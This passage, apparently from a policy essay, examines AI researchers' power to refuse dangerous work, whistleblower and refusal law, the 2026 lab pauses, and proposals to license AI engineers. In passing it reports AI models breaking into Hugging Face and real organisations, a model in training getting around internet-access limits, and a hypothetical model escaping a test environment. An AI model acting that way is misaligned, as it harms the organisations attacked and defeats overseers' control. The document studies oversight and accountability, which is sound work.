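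This reasoning also treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Suppose a company has 200 people who can carry out its largest training run and needs 120 of them. If one resigns, the run continues. If 81 resign, only 119 remain, and the run stops until the company hires or trains more people. But if those 81 would all prefer to stop the run, and each stays because a single resignation would achieve nothing, the run goes ahead. To avoid this, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, suggests in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people ask which rules would be good for everyone in a similar situation to follow, instead of judging each decision separately.

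Some staff think the benefits are worth the risk. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, but he also describes a future without poverty or disease. Anyone who thinks the benefits outweigh the risk has no reason to refuse the work, whether or not refusing would stop anything. But they cannot easily also argue that someone else would do the work anyway, because that person would then bring about the benefits too.

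The most common argument inside the companies may be that rivals would continue. This applies the substitution condition to companies instead of individuals. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer could build the same thing. Companies are in some ways easier to coordinate than individual researchers, because only a few can train a leading model. But executives fear that an agreement to slow down could break competition law, and each company would need to check that the others were keeping to it. The argument is therefore a better reason to seek an enforceable agreement than to continue as before. Coxon thought his colleagues sometimes exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify going faster.

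### Will AI make the staff easier to replace?

In May 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers have about as much power over their employers as they will ever have. They are hard to replace today, but they are building systems meant to do their jobs. If they succeed, Lovely warns them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours".

In the invented training run, if AI tools let the company manage with 60 people instead of 120, then 141 of the 200 staff would have to refuse to stop the run, up from 81. That raises the threshold from about 40% of the staff to 70%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

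Anthropic has published figures that suggest the change has begun. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

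Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. Help Net Security reported in September that agents at OpenAI needed human help with more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

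Companies also still pay their best researchers as if they were very hard to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) puts some of the packages offered in 2025 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Automation could even give more power to the few people who supervise the agents, as long as the company cannot do without them. These figures cannot show how many people a company could lose before a training run stopped, but Lovely is probably right that researchers' leverage is shrinking, which gives those who plan to use it someday a reason not to wait.

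### What the law protects

Most law written for AI staff protects people who report a danger. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The protection in SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher would probably not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups such as METR. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, similar to part of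 what the 2024 letter asked for.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose certain security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues think this danger standard suits frontier AI better than California's, because workers would not have to predict a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

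According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass his bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses that month. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

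American law on refusing dangerous work mostly protects workers who are themselves in danger. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two men at an Ohio factory refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. Whirlpool sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The US Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule that protects workers who refuse in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if the employer will not fix the problem and there is no time to use the usual official channels. An engineer who is physically safe while training a model cannot use this rule.

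British law also covers danger to other people. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger that he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In a 1999 case, a chef said he had lost his job for refusing to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. A DeepMind researcher in London might therefore be able to claim this protection for refusing to release a model that was about to hurt people. The researcher would find it much harder to argue that a training run was an imminent danger if the harm might come years later, from a model that did not yet exist.

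Congress has given some American workers the right to refuse work that would endanger the public. Commercial truck and bus drivers, for example, may refuse to drive a vehicle if its condition gives them a reasonable fear that it will seriously injure them or someone else. A driver can cite worn brakes as evidence, but AI researchers have no comparable agreed test for whether a model is dangerous.

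Some state laws are broader. New York protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. This law comes the closest of these to covering a refusal to train or release a model. New Jersey, where Grace Pierce lost her case over the saccharin formula, passed a law in 1986 that protects some refusals based on public policy about health and safety. Neither law mentions AI, and no court seems to have applied either to a frontier model.

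OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the law protects employees who refuse to take part in something only if taking part would break a law or regulation. SB 53 may help indirectly, because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for not following it. If a manager told an engineer to release a model in breach of the framework, the engineer could argue that she was refusing to break the law. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court. A company can also rewrite its framework, and staff lose a legal ground for refusing with each promise it removes.

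### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy thus rests on the argument that rivals would continue if Anthropic paused. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

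According to Lovely, Google agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks) that DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015.

Companies did pause some work after the Hugging Face breach, though the pauses were limited:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it paused | What had happened |
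|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run of one kind of training until 28 August | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders; some higher-risk training for several weeks | Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests |
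| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | On 20 September a model in training got around limits on its internet access |

These pauses look more like responses to security failures than concessions to staff. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the breach did not get a pause, but the company paused some training within weeks of the breach. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on records of the attack, flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. The company built those monitors knowing what had happened, so the result is not a fair test of what earlier monitoring would have caught, but it does suggest that the employees' warning had merit.

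Staff may have had more influence on what executives said. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. International Business Times, summarising a report by Axios, describes elite researchers as an unusual force in company policy. Axios' example was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned plans for a further $25 million in political spending.

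But executives were also under pressure from outside. On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to agree on a common pace, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Members of Congress from both parties wanted investigations. There was also strong pressure to keep going, since OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year. No single cause explains Amodei's essay, and he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

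A company that pauses also decides when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The House Democrats asked it to wait until independent oversight existed, but neither they nor OpenAI's researchers had the authority to make it wait.

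## The proposal to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine or law. No decision about an AI model is legally reserved for a licensed engineer, as some decisions on a building site are, so researchers who want their company to delay deployment can only try to persuade it.

Sharma sets out the plan to license AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She thinks that AI causes harm mostly because engineers make bad decisions, either because they lack the skills or because their employers rush them. One of her examples is the rush to build AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 in 2020. Developers built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks, and a review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma expects that engineers would be more reluctant to sell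 a tool like that to a hospital if they could lose their livelihood for it.

### Who would need a licence

Sharma would require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. American states license most professions, but she prefers a single federal board because AI products cross borders easily. The board would define AI engineering. The definition would include training a model, but she leaves open whether it would include collecting the data or testing the model. She expects the definition to change over time, as it has in medicine, where nurse practitioners now do some work that only doctors once did.

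Applicants would study at an accredited university and show that they are competent. Many universities already teach similar AI courses, but Sharma found that very few required students to study safety, security or ethics. She would make these subjects compulsory.

Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence. Sharma compares them to medical researchers who do not treat patients. The exemption would be hard to apply at a frontier developer, where the same people often do the research and build the product. It is also based on the assumption that the danger begins when the public gets the product, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

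Mittelstadt doubts that AI development is much like medicine, but he still suggested licensing some developers, starting with those who build riskier systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He called it a "regulatory oddity" that society licenses professionals but not the people who build machines to replace them.

### Standards, discipline and lawsuits

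Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, tested drafts in practice and invited public criticism. She considers the ACM's code and the US government's work on AI standards threadbare in comparison.

A tribunal would investigate complaints from colleagues and the public. It could fine engineers, restrict the kind of work they do, or suspend or revoke their licences. Medical boards are short of money and often slow to act, so Sharma wants Congress to fund the AI board well and make its proceedings open. She also suggests letting a separate body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

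Under the plan, people harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, which is a professional's failure to work to the standard of their profession. They could sue even if they had never had a contract with her, and she could not use a contract to escape her duty to meet that standard.

Licensing would also protect careful engineers in court. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry was careless, but in a malpractice case it has to judge professionals by what competent colleagues customarily do, a standard called customary care. American courts have refused to apply this standard to programmers, partly because they are unlicensed. A licensed engineer who had followed an accepted practice would have a strong defence, even if many of her colleagues preferred a different practice.

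That defence could also protect bad practice. If every company released models after superficial tests, an engineer who did the same could say she had met the customary standard. The plan would therefore improve safety only if the profession adopted standards stricter than companies' current practice.

### Refusing without resigning

Sharma argues that licensed engineers could refuse an order that conflicted with their professional standards. She compares them to doctors, who can refuse a hospital's demand to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating patients badly. If the profession decided that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest and prohibited it, Meta could not make its engineers publish them.

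She also thinks employers would give fewer such orders. A company would probably pay for its engineers' malpractice insurance, and might be liable itself if it told them to do something unsafe. Engineers could take their licences elsewhere or start a company, so they would depend less on their current employer.

Some of the refusals Sharma has in mind go beyond technical standards. She suggests that engineers might decline to build facial recognition for law enforcement until conditions improve. According to a government report she cites, only 5% of the 200 FBI agents with access to the technology had completed the training for it. An engineer who refused for that reason would be making a moral judgment about her customer. Unless the profession had written a rule about such customers, she would be in much the same position as Grace Pierce, who lost her case because she could point only to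 a general duty to do no harm.

Sharma discussed the subject again in an October 2026 interview, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). When she wrote the article, she was thinking mainly of harms such as misinformation and racial bias, and had not expected AI agents to start hacking organisations so soon. She said professional status would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign", and that a professional association would protect its members.

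She also told Gosier that her proposal was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". The engineers who build the products first need to be able to meet freely, share information and learn from each other. This would be difficult at companies that closely control what staff tell outsiders. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over such controls.

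Sharma's plan includes penalties for an engineer who gives in to an unsafe order but lacks a rule against firing one who refuses. Pierce had a medical licence and still ended up without a job.

### A dilemma for two developers

The gap matters because developers who object to harmful software may risk their jobs. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a hypothetical team that discovers its hiring software discriminates against minorities. Removing the bias might make the product perform worse. If the developers complain, managers may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues say developers at conferences have often asked them whether to risk their jobs over problems like this.

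They call the situation a social dilemma, meaning that society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people don't because each of them would lose too much by doing so. They make the argument in words, and a small invented example shows how it works.

Suppose Ana and Ben are developers at a company that wants to sell a discriminatory hiring tool, and either of them could finish it alone. Each values their job at 6. If the company sells the tool, each loses 4 from living in a society that uses it. If only one refuses, the company fires that person and gives the other a promotion worth 5. If both refuse, the company cannot replace them, so it keeps them and abandons the tool. The table shows what each would gain or lose, first with no penalty and then with a penalty of 7 for anyone who agrees to do the work.

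| What they do | Ana, no penalty | Ben, no penalty | Ana, penalty of 7 | Ben, penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only Ana refuses | −4 | 7 | −4 | 0 |
| Only Ben refuses | 7 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Both agree | 2 | 2 | −5 | −5 |

With no penalty, Ana does better by agreeing, whatever Ben does. If he refuses, she gets 7 instead of 6. If he agrees, she gets 2 instead of −4. Ben faces the same choice, so both agree and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both refused. With a penalty of 7 for agreeing, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

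A smaller penalty can be enough if Ana and Ben trust each other to refuse. If Ana is sure that Ben will refuse, she gains only 1 by agreeing, so any penalty above 1 will stop her. If she expects him to agree, she would lose a job worth 6 by refusing and the company would sell the tool anyway, so the penalty has to be above 6. With a penalty between 1 and 6, each will do what they expect the other to do. This is why Luegenbiehl and Davis thought it so important for an engineer to know that her colleagues would raise the same objection.

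The penalty also has to be likely. If a board catches only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 60 to average more than 6 per breach, and 60 is ten times the value of Ana's job. Losing a licence for life might be that bad, but a fine or a short suspension would not be.

Protecting the person who refuses makes the problem much easier. Suppose the law stopped the company from firing Ana. If Ben agreed and she refused, she would keep her job and get 6 − 4 = 2, the same as if she had agreed too. Any penalty above 1 would then be enough, even if she did not trust Ben at all.

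Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. An association in each country would keep a register of developers and maintain a professional code, and a developer who broke the code could lose her licence. They think employers would then rarely try to replace someone who refused to break the code, because the employers would know that any replacement followed it too.

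They also see a dilemma for companies, because one that slows down to be careful may lose business to one that doesn't. They would solve it through developers, since a company cannot compete by doing unethical work if it cannot find developers willing to do it.

That solution requires almost every developer to refuse, which seems unlikely. Even in medicine, the profession that Strümke and colleagues chose as their model, many American doctors were willing to help with executions despite the AMA's rule. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they hope, and that nobody can test the idea by randomly assigning it to only some societies.

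### Is AI too different from medicine?

Mittelstadt's doubts rest on four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: a common aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong accountability. Hospitals, for instance, have ethics committees and past decisions to guide them in difficult cases. Mittelstadt notes that researchers have tried their methods for building ethical values into technology mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to finish quickly and make a profit.

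Missing accountability is a reason to introduce licences, because a board can revoke them. A profession can also develop a history and working methods over time. Sharma notes that in the mid-nineteenth century perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some educated surgeons would drop an instrument and keep using it. Licensing and longer training helped turn medicine into a respected profession. Strümke and colleagues similarly complain that critics treat the obstacles to an AI profession as permanent.

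The lack of a common aim is a harder problem. Doctors and patients usually both want the patient to get better. An AI company's shareholders, its customers and the public often want different things, and its engineers may disagree about whether a more capable model would be good for the world. No licensing board could settle these disagreements, but a profession can agree on a standard without agreeing on what the work is for. Structural engineers may disagree about whether a town should have a casino and still agree on how strong its roof must be. AI engineers could agree on a test that a model must pass before release, even if some of them would rather nobody had built it.

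Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, thinks computing's professional norms are immature and can still develop. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to "a late-stage teenager" that has only just noticed its powers. Computer science began in the 1950s and 1960s, but he thinks its graduates became powerful only in the 2000s.

Reich contrasted AI research with gene editing. After He Jiankui edited human embryos, other scientists shunned him and no journal would publish his papers. Reich doubted that most people could name an AI scientist who had been cast out because of a model. He thought someone could build a system that supposedly predicted from people's faces whether they would commit a crime without harming their own career.

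He wanted the most prominent AI scientists to speak up for professional norms. He also wanted panels to check risky projects, like those that review medical experiments. He thought one company's code of conduct did little good, because a less responsible company could ignore it. Stanford HAI also reports that he wanted outside regulation, such as agencies to audit algorithms, so he did not expect norms to be enough.

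Reich is right that an immature field can change, but gene editing is a less encouraging example than he suggests. Scientists' disapproval did not stop He Jiankui from producing edited babies, and much of his punishment came from a Chinese court. Reich also noted that professions often act only after a scandal, such as the Nazi medical experiments, but researchers who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone do not want to wait for one.

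### When the experts disagree

Bryan Choi, a law professor who has proposed treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, doubts that AI developers are ready for the same treatment. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he notes that many scholars think people who build AI have special duties to the public, but that there is little agreement on what those duties are.

For now, Choi prefers strict liability, under which defendants pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agreed. Later, Choi would have courts apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and the work requires judgment, and ordinary reasonable care where experts have agreed on basic standards.

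Sharma replies that the field needs to professionalise because it is young and has no agreed standards. She is right that someone has to start writing standards, but Choi's approach could start sooner, since a court would not need to know what a careful engineer does. Strict liability would give a company a financial reason to listen to its engineers, but they would still have no rule to cite when the company decided a risk was worth taking. It would also work badly for the worst disasters, which could cost more than any company could pay.

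Disagreement among experts causes another problem for Sharma's plan. She wants customary care to protect engineers who hold a respectable minority view, so that the field can keep experimenting. But if one engineer refused to approve a model, a manager could look for another who honestly disagreed, as with a doubtful building design, and that engineer could approve it without committing malpractice. A licence would therefore make refusal effective only where the profession had adopted a definite limit.

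### A closed guild

Licensing can also benefit the people who already have licences, by keeping newcomers out and prices high. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify, but argues that licensing makes sense when customers cannot judge the quality of the work and bad work can hurt other people.

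To prevent abuse, she would give the board equal numbers of members who practise AI engineering and members who do not. She also relies on competition law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board and held that state licensing boards could face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervised them.

These safeguards mainly protect against selfish practitioners, but in AI the employers may be a bigger problem. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so the board's expert members would often come from those companies or hope to work for them. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology firms might support a professional association in order to influence its code. The companies could then get their existing practices adopted as the official standard, and an engineer who objected would be opposing her profession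 as well as her employer.

### Work that moves abroad

An American licence would not bind engineers in other countries. In her 2026 interview, Sharma said slowing down was important, but she did not think the United States would do it unless its competitors agreed to do the same. Chinese laboratories were producing models of comparable power, and she saw little reason for them to stop without an international agreement. Without one, a foreign laboratory could take on a project that American engineers had refused because of their standards.

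Congress could reduce this problem by attaching the requirement to sales. If no company could sell a model in the United States without a licensed engineer's approval, foreign developers would also need that approval to sell to American customers. The rule would not cover models used only abroad, and it would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download for free.

An international code might reach further than national law. Strümke and colleagues note that the World Medical Association's declarations on medical ethics do not depend on any country's law, and that national associations base their own codes on them. They hope AI developers can agree on shared values first and then set up a licensing scheme in each country. This would help engineers everywhere recognise the same kinds of unsafe work, but the penalties would still depend on governments, and some governments might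 want that unsafe work done.

### Harm that no single engineer causes

Large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt argues that people can rarely trace a problem to one member or decision. Often nobody fully understands the system. He therefore wants more attention to the ethics of companies, and warns that a focus on individual professionals can distract from a harmful business model.

Sharma's answer draws on the 1981 collapse of two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers found instead that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for the whole structure. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of training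 data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Requiring a licensed engineer to approve each model would settle whom to blame and give one person a clear opportunity to refuse. But the person who approves a large model has no way to work out how it will behave that is comparable to checking another engineer's calculations for a walkway. A company could also choose someone agreeable for the job and let them take the blame when something goes wrong. The requirement would be fairer if the engineer had to confirm only things she could check, such as whether the team had run every required test and the model had passed. The company would remain liable for harm that the tests could not have predicted.

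### An oath for AI engineers

Despite the title of her article, Sharma relies much more on licences and tribunals than on an oath. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, wrote an oath for AI engineers after watching her son recite one at a ceremony for medical students. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) named the oath after Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned that people could lose control of AI.

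Some of Suskind's promises are too general to guide a decision. One is to use one's skills "to improve human life, not diminish it", which almost any engineer could claim to be doing on almost any project. Other promises are more specific, such as not to build systems designed to deceive people and not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed".

That last promise comes closest to a rule for refusing work. Read strictly, it would forbid an engineer from publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. In the experiments on honesty oaths, the most effective wording named a particular act, so this promise would probably influence people more than the general ones. But the oath sets no penalty for breaking it and does not protect anyone who keeps it. Suskind offers it as a starting point for people who know the field better.

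### A model that fails its safety test

A hypothetical case shows what a licensing law would need to contain. Before a company may sell a model, testers must run it 50 times in a closed environment, and the model fails if it escapes even once. The model escapes in one run. The manager calls this a fluke, says a rival is about to release a similar model, and tells the responsible engineer to approve the release, but she refuses.

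Her refusal will hold only if the profession already has a rule against selling a model that fails this test. If she had to propose the limit herself that evening, she would be in the same position as the engineers at Morton Thiokol. The law must also prohibit any release without a licensed engineer's approval, which Texas never did for software.

The rule also has to cover repeated tests. If the model escapes in 2% of runs, the chance that it completes 50 runs without escaping is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the manager can run the whole test three times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. The standard should therefore count every run and require the company to fix a model that fails before testing it again.

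The manager may next ask another licensed engineer to approve the model. That engineer should have to review all the evidence herself, including the failed test, and a board must be able to take away her licence if she approves the model anyway. The board would need the right to see test records that the company considers secret. It would also need someone who could rule on a dispute within days, because a tribunal that meets months later cannot stop a release. A quick ruling would also help the company if the first engineer had misread the standard.

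Finally, the law would have to forbid the company to dismiss the engineer, demote her or cut her pay for refusing, and let her return to work quickly if it dismissed her anyway. If the company claimed that it had fired her for another reason, it should have to prove that. Congress could also make managers liable to fines, as it did to protect Boeing's certification staff, though the staff still faced pressure afterward.

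Sharma's plan would provide the standard, the board and the penalty for approving an unsafe model. Congress would have to add the protection against dismissal and the quick ruling. Even then, the company could use the model internally for its own research instead of selling it. Sharma's licence covers commercial products, so the engineer might have no say over that use. To give her a say, Congress would have to extend the rules to training and internal use, and require licences for many of the researchers Sharma wants to exempt.
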